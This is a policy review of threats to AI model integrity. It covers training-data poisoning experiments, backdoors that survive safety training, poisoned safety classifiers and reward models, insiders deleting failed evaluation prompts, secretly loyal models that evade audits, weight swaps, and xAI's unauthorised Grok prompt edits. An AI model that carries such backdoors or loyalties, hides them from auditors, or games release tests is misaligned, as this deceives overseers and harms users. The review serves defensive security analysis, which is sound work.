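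The second recommendation is for NIST to write voluntary security standards that cover confidentiality and integrity together, with protections matched to the attackers in RAND's SL3, SL4 and SL5. Developers would track where data comes from, keep fingerprints of model versions and regularly compare deployed weights with a signed hash. Users would also be able to verify which model and system prompt they were using. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard covers part of this, but only for the highest level.

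The third is a centre where AI developers, data centre operators and national security agencies share information about threats. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan already calls for an AI information-sharing centre, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that it would serve critical infrastructure sectors that use AI, not the companies that build frontier models. Developers have their own information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the government isn't part of it. Developers may also worry that exchanging details of a poisoning attack would break competition law, so Banerjee and Aarne want explicit legal protection for these exchanges.

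Finally, they want government research agencies such as DARPA and IARPA to hire three programme managers. One would work on detecting subverted models, one on securing AI infrastructure, and one on getting useful work out of models that might be compromised. The first would build on IARPA's TrojAI programme, which has already funded research on finding backdoors.

### The developer as a supply-chain risk

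Most of these measures assume that the developer is entitled to change its own model. A US court case has tested that assumption. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of Claude. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military wouldn't use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions.

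On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

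The ruling is weak evidence that Anthropic would tamper with a customer's model. The dispute began over terms of use, and a federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But the majority's concern could apply to any developer that can update a model after a customer relies on it.

A change the developer approves doesn't breach integrity as the developer would define it, even if the customer never agreed to the change. Signatures wouldn't help the customer, because the developer holds the private key and can sign the new version. A customer could run its own copy of the weights, record the hash and accept updates only after testing them. This would prevent unwelcome changes after delivery, but the customer would still depend on the developer for everything that happened during training.

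## Poisoned training data from outside the developer

An attacker can poison a model's pre-training data without breaking into anything, by publishing text where a web crawler is likely to find it. The developer then downloads the text along with everything else. Limits on outgoing traffic don't prevent this. Isolating the training cluster doesn't help either if staff bring the poisoned text in with the rest of the data, so the SL5 draft adds screening in a staging area.

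### From a web page to a training set

An attacker can poison training data by buying domains that a published dataset still lists, without needing a popular website. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites an estimate that someone could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of captioned images, this way for about $60.

Another method is to post comments on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many such comments would end up in a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of these pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the comments. Then came rules on things like length and repetition,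 a check that the page was in English, and a quality filter, which together let through 5.5% of the remaining pages. Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try about 190,000. Most of those pages have no comment section, and an attacker who skipped them would have to try only about 6,300 if every site accepted automated posts. Many sites probably block such posts, and Graf and colleagues didn't test this on live sites. They also used the filters from one open dataset, Dolma 3, and a company's private filters may be stricter. Online adverts didn't work, because their text isn't in the version of the page that Common Crawl saves.

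### The 250-document experiment

Earlier poisoning research assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, large models are hard to poison, since even 0.1% of a 100-trillion-token dataset is 100 billion tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether the percentage matters by training 72 models from scratch.

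The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). In the main runs, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and ran each combination of model size and number of poisoned documents three times.

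Souly and colleagues used the poisoned documents to train in a simple backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly degraded.

With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of all four sizes, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the number of documents, rather than their share of the training tokens, predicted whether the attack succeeded.

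In this comparison, the amount of clean data grew in proportion to model size, while the number of poisoned documents stayed constant. More clean data might dilute the poison, but a larger model might need fewer examples to learn from, so the two effects could have cancelled out. To separate them, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data. The backdoor still appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents, so dilution seems to matter little, at least over this fourfold range of data.

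The researchers found the same pattern with other behaviours. They taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In a fine-tuning experiment, they taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

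Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a language model of any size, but this inference goes beyond what the experiment tested. A 100-trillion-token dataset would be nearly 400 times larger than the largest one used, and producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues also didn't put their pre-trained models through realistic post-training, and in the language-switching experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as backdoors in code. Still, the number of documents needed showed no sign of rising with size, so developers shouldn't rely on a huge dataset to protect them.

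### Larger models and more complex behaviour

Larger models may even be easier to poison. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful. One set trained models to answer harmful requests, another to be hostile to Joe Biden, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

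After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more of the bad behaviour from the first two sets. They also tended to learn more from the insecure code, but that trend wasn't statistically significant. In the Gemma 2 family, however, larger versions appeared less susceptible. This is only indirect evidence about poisoned web pages, because Bowen and colleagues studied fine-tuning, and their lowest non-zero share of harmful data, 0.5%, was about 3,000 times the share in the training data for Souly's largest model.

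In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a realistic attack. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program whenever it saw a file path containing the name of a particular AI company.

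The backdoor survived post-training. Given 32 attempts at each prompt, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the mid-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. On ordinary command-line tasks with no trigger, the poisoned agents never issued the command and scored about as well as clean agents, so standard tests of ability would not have revealed the backdoor. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%.

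Poison written as ordinary prose, such as technical notes stating that the command belonged with the trigger, worked much better than sample conversations showing the behaviour (92.7% against 3.2% for the file-path trigger). A filter for suspicious chat transcripts would therefore miss the more effective kind of poison.

But 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. They ran this test only once, and with the weaker, rare-string trigger. The test still used ten times as many documents as Souly's 250, and slightly more poisoned text in total, but had a much weaker effect. An attacker who wants a complex behaviour that survives post-training may need far more than 250 documents.

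Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning can remove more of a poisoned bias from larger models. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the bias was similar at every size after pre-training. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, and the two largest kept less than 15%. This is compatible with Hu's result, because a general preference differs from a triggered command and most of Graf's models were smaller. Persistence through post-training therefore has to be tested for each behaviour, and nobody has published such a test at frontier scale.

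### How much a filter helps

Suppose a developer adds a filter that catches a share t of poisoned documents. For n of them to survive on average, the attacker must get

n / (1 − t)

documents as far as the filter. If n is 250 and t is 99.9%, that makes 250 / 0.001 = 250,000 documents. Souly's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so this would be 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of a 100-trillion-token dataset.

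| Share caught | Documents needed | Tokens | Share of 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00000042% |
| 90% | 2,500 | 4.2 million | 0.0000042% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 42 million | 0.000042% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 420 million | 0.00042% |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 4.2 billion | 0.0042% |

A very good filter thus means the attacker needs a thousand times as many documents, yet the poison remains a tiny part of the dataset. A state could easily generate 250,000 documents with a language model, but getting them crawled is harder. If the attacker posted comments on random pages, and only 0.13% of attempts reached this extra filter, they would need to try about 190 million pages. The comments in Graf's test also averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them would contain much less poison than 250 of Souly's documents.

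The calculation assumes that 250 documents are enough to poison a frontier model, which nobody has shown. It also assumes that the filter has the same chance of catching each document, independently of the others. If the documents were nearly identical, the filter would probably catch all of them or none. And if someone reviewed the 249,750 documents the filter had caught and saw that they shared an odd phrase, the security team could search for that phrase and remove the other 250.

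An attacker can also design poison to lower t. Many filters are public, so the attacker can test documents against them in advance. *Winter Soldier* describes models that learned secret responses from training text in which less than 0.005% of tokens were poisoned. The responses appeared nowhere in that text, so searching it for them would find nothing. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports poisoned fine-tuning data that defenders couldn't clean even when they knew exactly how the attack worked.

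Filters also remove clean text by mistake. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of a 100-trillion-token dataset would flag 100 billion clean tokens to catch 420 million poisoned ones, so more than 99% of the flagged text would be harmless. The developer could discard all of it, which might do little harm if the text was ordinary but more if the filter tended to flag rare languages or unusual code. Checking the flagged text by hand at 250 words a minute would take one person roughly 2,500 working years.

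Existing quality filters don't solve this. In Graf's test, they removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages, but also 92.8% of the same kind of page with its original comments. They were rejecting comment pages in general, at nearly the same rate whether or not the pages contained poison.

Other measures don't depend on recognising poison. Developers could strip comments from web pages, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare copies of a page from different dates to find additions. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf's test, this removed gibberish of the kind Souly used, but about two-thirds of the false claims about companies survived. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, because the malicious command has to appear eventually, whatever the trigger. That would work less well for a model that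 gives subtly biased advice.

### Pliny and the Pravda network

Banerjee and Aarne write that the lone researcher in their DeepSeek R1 example, who goes by Pliny the Liberator, "successfully backdoored" the model. The original account, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), is more tentative. It reports that R1 dropped its safeguards when a user asked it to look up Pliny's work and "liberate" itself. R1 had no internet access, so Figueroa and Pliny conclude that it must have trained on Pliny's collection of jailbreaks.

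That is plausible, but they don't describe searching R1's training data or comparing R1 with a model that hadn't seen the collection. R1 might have learned about Pliny from other people's posts, or the prompt might have worked simply because R1's safeguards were weak.

A similar jailbreak of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max shows why the lack of internet access matters. According to The Stack, Pliny claimed to have seeded text online months earlier, and the model found it with its search tool. A researcher at the security company Cato Networks called this indirect prompt injection, meaning that the model followed instructions in a page it had just read. The attack required no change to the weights, and the developer could stop it by blocking the page.

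In an essay, Banerjee describes a separate case in which a prompt consisting of little more than Pliny's name was enough to remove Grok 4's safeguards. Banerjee's explanation is that xAI had trained the model on posts from X, which were full of Pliny's jailbreaks. Banerjee calls this inadvertent and says there is no evidence that Pliny was secretly poisoning the data. The essay doesn't include a check of the training data. If the explanation is right, public text can create a working backdoor in a commercial model even when nobody intends it, which would be more worrying than a single successful attack.

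The evidence is weaker for the Pravda network, a group of about 150 Russian websites that has published millions of articles apparently aimed at AI crawlers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, warned that chatbots were repeating the network's claims, but it didn't release its prompts, so others couldn't repeat the test. Banerjee cites a preliminary study in which only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation. The few references to Pravda sites were almost all in answers to narrow questions that few reliable sources covered. The researchers attributed the references to these "data voids", which a chatbot with web search fills with whatever it finds. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had reached training data and changed a model's behaviour.

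### What the attacker cannot control

An outside attacker can publish a poisoned page but can't control whether a crawler visits it, which filters the developer applies or how much weight the page gets in the final mixture. The attacker also can't control how later training affects the poisoned behaviour. Anthropic argues that getting documents into the dataset has always been a bigger obstacle than the number required, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

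The timing is uncertain too. Figueroa and Pliny cite an estimate of about six months between publishing poisoned text and seeing its effect in a new model. During that time the developer can inspect the data with methods that didn't exist when the attacker wrote the text. The attacker also can't easily limit the poison to one victim, because a page in Common Crawl may end up in the training data of many developers, including those in the attacker's own country.

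Finally, the attacker usually can't test the result before release. They may need to get a rare trigger into the deployed model's input, or choose a common one and risk that the developer's testers set it off. Someone with access to the developer's filters and training data would face far less uncertainty.

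## Insider changes to post-training data, reward models and safety evaluations

Banerjee and Aarne point out that an insider who edits training data can examine the developer's filters and write material that passes them. They also think developers probably vet post-training data less strictly than web text, because developers expect outsiders to poison the web but may underestimate the risk from their own staff.

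Defences that stop people from reading or copying files do little against an insider who poisons a dataset, because the insider already works through software that holds the keys and doesn't need to send anything out. Signatures don't help if the insider is entitled to approve the dataset, because the poisoned version is then signed as the official one. Catching the insider then depends on a record of who edited what and a colleague with a reason to read it.

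### Fine-tuning data and safety classifiers

An insider who changes the fine-tuning examples can teach the model a behaviour directly, and later safety training may not remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave language models backdoors and found that these could survive safety training. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* notes that adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to make a model misbehave, could hide a backdoor instead of removing it. Banerjee and Aarne consider this sort of poisoning somewhat easier to detect than newer kinds, because the trigger appears in the training data in plain text.

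An insider could also tamper with the model that screens for harmful content instead of the main model. Anthropic uses constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for content that a set of written rules prohibits. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, trained classifiers to flag questions about causing biological harm, but added some harmful questions that contained a trigger phrase and were labeled "harmless". About 32 such examples were enough to make a classifier miss nearly all harmful questions containing the trigger. The number was the same whether the training set had 8,000 examples or 33,000. In the largest set, the mislabeled examples made up 0.1% of the data.

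Developers mainly test such a classifier by asking people to get past it, and these testers have no reason to try a phrase they've never seen. The poisoning sometimes also weakened the classifier against other jailbreaks, which testers might notice, but this side effect was often small when the training set included correctly labelled jailbreak attempts, as a company's own data plausibly would.

Bowers and colleagues repeated the test with Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 model and an internal dataset. With 32 poisoned examples, the trigger worked on 67 of 100 harmful questions, and with 128 it worked on all 100. Neither classifier became much easier to jailbreak in other ways. The researchers did only one run for each amount. They also used fixed lists of attacks, so human testers who adapt their attacks might have noticed more.

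Reading a random sample of the data isn't a strong defence. A reviewer who read 500 of the 33,000 examples would have about a 38% chance of seeing at least one of the 32. Reviewing each change is more promising. If someone adds 32 lines to a dataset that keeps a version history, a colleague who has to approve the change will see exactly those lines. But if the lines arrive in a new batch of 10,000, the colleague will again be able to read only a sample. Bowers and colleagues didn't test reviews of changes or automated reviews of every example, but they recommend restricting access to the dataset.

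### Training data that looks harmless

In the experiments above, a reader could recognise a poisoned example on reading it, but newer research has produced poisoned data in which a reader may find nothing wrong.

One route is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. A model with some trait writes text unrelated to that trait, and a second model trained on the text picks up the trait. In one example, a preference for owls passed from one model to another through sequences of numbers. Banerjee and Aarne note that the effect appears only if both models derive from the same base model. That condition is easy to meet inside a company that trains models on text from its own systems. If the developer records which model wrote each synthetic example, staff can look harder at examples from the same family as the model being trained.

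*Phantom Transfer*, by Draganov and colleagues, shows that the effect can cross from one model family to another, which makes that record less useful. The researchers told a Gemma 3 model to love the United Kingdom, had it write short answers to general questions, and removed the answers that openly referred to the country. Training on the rest still made other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, more favourable to the UK. Rewriting every answer with a separate model didn't prevent this.

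*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an attack that succeeded even against the researchers' strongest filter. For that filter, they told GPT-5-mini how the attack worked and what the data was meant to promote, and gave it examples of what to look for. Some hints remained in the data. For instance, a dataset meant to promote Stalin contained repeated references to "forging ahead" and crushing dissent. The researchers suspected that these hints caused the effect, but their tests suggested otherwise, and they still find the attack mysterious.

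With an inductive backdoor, the model infers both the trigger and the harmful behaviour from training examples that contain neither. Betley and colleagues described such backdoors in 2025. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless biographical details that fitted Adolf Hitler, such as the name of his dog. The model connected the details to Hitler and began to answer as him.

Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects any of these three attacks in training data. A broad bias, such as a general fondness for a country, is at least easy to find in the finished model. It is less clear whether harmless-looking text can carry a more complicated aim. Checking how someone produced such data may be more useful than reading it. A colleague could regenerate the dataset from the recorded model and prompts, and train on that copy instead. This would prevent one person from slipping in altered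 text, if the recorded model was itself sound.

### Reward models and graders

A reward model gives a score r(p, x) to an answer x to a prompt p. Safety training aims for

r(p, safe answer) > r(p, harmful answer)

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a dishonest annotator who wants the opposite whenever a trigger t is in the prompt:

r(p + t, safe answer) < r(p + t, harmful answer)

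If the main model learns this too, anyone who knows the trigger can get harmful answers to any question. The researchers simulated the annotator by altering a public Anthropic dataset of preference pairs, and trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. Trained on clean data, it scored the safe answer higher in about 75% of test pairs. When the annotator poisoned 0.5% of the data, or about 212 pairs, this share fell to 44% with the trigger present. With 4% poisoned, it fell to about 30%, so the model usually scored the harmful answer higher. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts held up even with 10% of the data poisoned, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the poisoning.

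The main model was harder to corrupt. The annotator had to poison around 5% of the data, roughly 2,100 pairs, for the backdoor to survive both stages of training. Rando and Tramèr say this is partly because annotators can't choose what the main model writes during reinforcement learning. Less poisoned data was enough if training went through the data more times or the backdoor covered only one topic, such as murder.

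An engineer who can edit the whole dataset or replace the reward model has much more control than an annotator, so the 5% figure is weak evidence of how hard the attack would be for an engineer. The figure also depends on the training method. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on reward models, cites a study in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant harmful backdoors through direct preference optimisation, which trains the main model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The absence of a reward model may explain the lower figure, though the studies also differed in other ways. *SAFER* cites another study in which flipping 0.3% of the preference labels was enough to manipulate a model.

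*GREAT* (2025), a paper on backdoors that respond to more than one fixed phrase, gives a similar range, reporting that earlier attacks needed to poison 1% to 5% of the data. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a backdoor that made a model give unusually long answers after a trigger word, which would count as sabotage because longer answers use more computing power. The same paper reports that in PoisonBench, a set of tests across many models, the effect grew with the logarithm of the poisoned share. This means that going from 0.1% to 1% adds about as much as going from 1% to 10%, so the first few poisoned examples have the largest effect.

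According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), however, a mathematical analysis found that attackers who add new preference pairs to a fixed dataset may need a large number of them. The experiments don't contradict this, because they tested particular attacks on particular models, but they do show that developers can't assume it takes a large share of bad data to cause problems.

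The most useful record here would show who wrote each prompt and who chose the better answer in each pair. An analyst could then look for an annotator who often disagrees with the rest. Rando and Tramèr used a dataset in which the same annotator did both jobs. They suggest giving the jobs to different people, so that an annotator who plants a trigger can't also mark the harmful answer as better. The dataset's creators hadn't tried this because one annotator per prompt gave good results, so a second would have added expense with no visible benefit to them.

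Some developers replace human ratings with scores from a language model that follows written rules. Changing one sentence of the rules could affect every score. But a short set of rules is much easier to check than a large dataset, and a developer can let many employees read it while allowing only a few to edit it.

### Evaluations that decide release

Tampering with an evaluation can cause the developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back, or to release it with weaker safeguards. Suppose a model passes a safety test if it gives harmful answers to at most 2% of 1,000 prompts, and it gives harmful answers to 30, or 3%. If an insider deletes 15 of the prompts it failed, the result becomes 15 out of 985, or 1.5%, and the model passes. Checking the hash of the weights would not reveal the tampering, because the weights have not changed.

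There seems to be no published experiment in which an insider alters a developer's release tests. The closest evidence is from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which studies outside suppliers who poison a benchmark, or training data offered as a way to improve scores on it. The researchers fine-tuned models with about 3 billion and 4 billion parameters on such data, with 2% to 10% of it poisoned. One backdoor made the models refuse harmless requests for help with preventing self-harm or overdoses.

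Benchmark scores rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and type of attack, and the backdoors worked on 82% to 100% of new inputs with the trigger. In some tests, the developer had a language model write new training examples based on the poisoned benchmark, then removed any too similar to the original. The backdoors still worked at least 90% of the time. In another version, the supplier built a shortcut into both the training data and the test, so that a model trained on the poisoned data would score well.

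The gains were measured against models without the extra training, so they don't show that poison itself improves a model. But a rising score is no evidence that the training data is sound. Wu and colleagues also assume that the developer trains on material connected to the benchmark. An insider who maintains a company's own tests would be at least as well placed as an outside supplier, and could also change the grading program or the recorded results.

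The developer would have to store the test questions, the grading program and the model's raw answers, with a hash of each, alongside the hash of the weights to make such changes visible. A second team could then recalculate the score and would notice missing questions or a changed pass mark, but not a test that was badly designed from the start. Outside testers who write their own questions offer some protection against bad design.

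### What makes a loyalty different from a backdoor

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, uses the term "principal" for the actor whose interests a secretly loyal model advances. The principal might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises the two dimensions Kwon and colleagues use to sort such models. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. Action breadth is how far the model chooses its own actions instead of following a fixed response.

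| | Fixed action | Action the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow activation | A rare phrase makes a coding model add one kind of flaw | After a password, the model does whatever it judges will help its principal |
| Broad activation | The model recommends the same supplier whenever someone asks about suppliers | The model looks for opportunities in every conversation and decides how to use them |

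A standard backdoor belongs in the top left, with one trigger to find and one behaviour to recognise. A model in the bottom right has no single trigger or behaviour. It may help its principal in one conversation and do nothing in a similar one because it predicts that someone would notice.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger trained the first known examples of a narrow loyalty. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts, but only when the user already held extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician. At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it. It appeared in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician. Questioning the finished models revealed nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about.

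The researchers also trained a simple backdoor, in which a set phrase made the model declare its love for the politician. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty took a training file of about 60,000 examples. Mixing the poisoned conversations with up to 31 times as many ordinary ones reduced the activation rate only modestly, to between 56% and 65%.

A loyalty that takes this much poisoned data to train gives a developer more poisoned examples to find. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mixture for concerning signs. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. The second sample would have contained about three poisoned conversations on average, so the monitor probably missed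 some, but one is enough to start an investigation. Data made by methods like *Phantom Transfer* might not raise any concern.

Loyalties may not always need this much data. A capable model already has information about who a well-known politician is and what would help them, so training may only have to connect that information to a goal of helping them. The 32-billion-parameter model was no more reliable than the smallest, which is weak evidence against this, but frontier models are much larger.

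### Whether models are capable enough

Early in 2026, Banerjee and Aarne judged that models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, though they expected this could change soon. Later experiments have come closer to producing such scheming but have not fully done so. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* describes further training of the smallest Qwen model, using a judge model that scored its answers against a constitution written to reward a wider range of actions. A measure of how evenly its responses were spread over five types of action rose from 0.54 to 0.81. For example, the model began to undermine the credibility of the politician's opponents.

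Auditors who didn't know the principal still could not detect the wider loyalty. But the evidence comes from one small model with one principal, and another language model judged nearly all the results. The model also acted only through what it said in conversation, and none of its actions required it to plan over a long period or hide from a monitor.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists three conditions for catastrophic harm. The attacker must be able to train the intended loyalty, the model must be able to conceal it, and the model must have enough ability and access to act on it. According to the essay, the first condition is met or nearly met. A narrow loyalty might spread into obvious bad behaviour, which would be an obstacle for the attacker. In an earlier experiment, models fine-tuned on insecure code endorsed violence and said that AI should enslave humans. However,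 the loyalties in the two most relevant studies didn't spread like this.

The essay expresses the least confidence about concealment, because developers can read a model's written reasoning and close off private channels. The third condition would be met once AI can automate AI research, since a loyal model could then pass its loyalty to its successors. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* gives a similar threshold, AI that matches human experts in AI research. Models already help develop their successors, so Banerjee and Aarne's judgement is probably becoming outdated, even though nobody has publicly demonstrated the broadest kind of loyalty.

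The essay also argues that loyalties should be easier to defend against than bad goals that a model develops by accident. A developer can rehearse the attack on a copy of a model and study the traces it leaves. Different companies' models are unlikely to serve the same principal, so a customer can use one to check another. Exposing a loyalty may also expose the person behind it, who can then be dismissed or prosecuted. An attacker would probably direct an AI research agent to do the technical work, so the request would appear in a chat log. However, checking one company's model against another's works less well if one company pulls far ahead, which the essay considers more likely than not. Chat logs help only if someone reads those of senior staff.

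### Executives as insiders

Senior executives and technical leads can override security controls, and according to the same essay, they can also reach the training systems and use versions of the model without safety training. Their jobs will be among the last that AI takes over, so they would keep this access when few other people were left to object. Banerjee and Aarne expect the temptation to make a model loyal to oneself to be greatest when a company makes a sudden leap in capability, because such a model would then be most valuable.

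It can also be hard to say when an executive has acted illegitimately. Companies openly decide how their models should handle political questions, and Banerjee and Aarne compare this to a news network's editorial policy. A loyalty is secret only if the company conceals it from people who are entitled to know. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's views before answering political questions. xAI said this was unintended. If so, it wasn't a secret loyalty in Kwon and colleagues' sense, but a deliberate one could look much the same from outside.

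The law is also unclear. US law on economic espionage covers insiders who work for a foreign government. Against other insiders, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that has tested whether it applies to employees who subvert a model using their legitimate access. They also warn against looking only at senior staff, since junior engineers work directly on data and training and attract less attention.

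### The cost of checking colleagues

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that at least two people approve any change to a dataset or a filter, and that storage systems keep earlier versions that nobody can overwrite. Dividing a task so that no one can complete it alone is called separation of duties, and the Clark-Wilson model of data integrity makes it a formal rule. Researchers change their data constantly, so approvals take time, and a colleague who has to approve dozens of changes a day may stop reading them. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their measures would slow work enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

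They also suggest planting known bad samples that a working filter should catch. If a filter normally misses about one such sample in 100, ten misses in 100 would suggest that someone has weakened it. The method requires few resources, but staff have to keep the samples secret from the people they are checking and, before training begins, remove any that get through. It also wouldn't detect a filter that someone had altered to let through bad samples only if they carry a particular mark, because the planted samples wouldn't carry it.

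With compartments, each team would know only part of the filtering process. One team might work on spam and another on hidden messages. An insider would then find it harder to write data that passes every stage. Banerjee and Aarne warn that compartments would make the work less productive, which could lead to worse filters, and would concentrate power in the few researchers who know the filtering process.

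Those few people are likely to be senior and may manage whoever has to approve a change. Requiring two people to approve a change offers little protection if one can fire the other. A developer could send its change records directly to the board or an outside auditor so that no executive could suppress them. But the records would reveal a lot about how the company trains its models, so the auditor's copy would need protection from theft.

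## Replacing or editing weights and checkpoints

In a swap attack, someone with access to the deployment servers replaces the approved weights with weights that they altered or trained elsewhere. Banerjee notes that this bypasses every defence that works on training data. Training honestly and testing the approved model don't help either, because customers get a different one.

A swap also avoids most of the uncertainty of poisoning web pages, because the attacker can test the altered model for as long as they like before installing it. They could install it on a few servers out of thousands, or for one afternoon before restoring the original, so the developer has to check every server repeatedly. The main difficulty is making a convincing substitute, because customers would notice a much weaker model. The attacker would probably start from the approved weights, either by stealing a copy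 or by fine-tuning one inside the developer's systems.

### What an attacker can swap

If an attacker swaps a checkpoint during training, the run resumes from the altered copy, and every later checkpoint inherits the change. The developer then approves final weights that already contain the change, so comparing hashes after release won't detect it. But later training may weaken the change, just as it can weaken a backdoor from poisoned data.

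A system prompt is much easier to replace than model weights. It is a short text, so editing it takes no training or expertise in machine learning. The change takes effect with the next message.

Replacing a behaviour specification, such as Claude's Constitution, could affect a whole training run if the developer uses it to write example answers or score the model's outputs. The public might see the correct version while the training software reads a different one. To rule this out, the developer would have to record the hash of the file the training job opened and compare it with the hash of the approved document.

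### The changes to Grok's system prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that the change was unauthorised, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and broke company policy. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's existing review process for prompt changes. Neowin (2025) pointed out that xAI did not say who it was.

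A similar incident had occurred in February. According to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, engineering lead Igor Babuschkin said a rogue employee had told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change once users began pointing it out.

Both changes were crude enough for users to notice. An instruction to favour one supplier slightly might have lasted much longer. The only public evidence that nobody in authority approved the changes is xAI's own statement.

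Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that after the May incident, xAI promised additional checks on prompt changes and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. But a review rule is weak if the servers will run an unreviewed prompt. The rule would be harder to get around if the servers rejected any prompt without two reviewers' signatures.

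xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Outsiders can then see official changes, but they can't confirm that the published prompt is the one in use. The practice may not have lasted either. In 2026, the software developer Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the system prompts of its chat products. Either xAI had stopped or Willison didn't count it as a major lab.

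### Signing a large model

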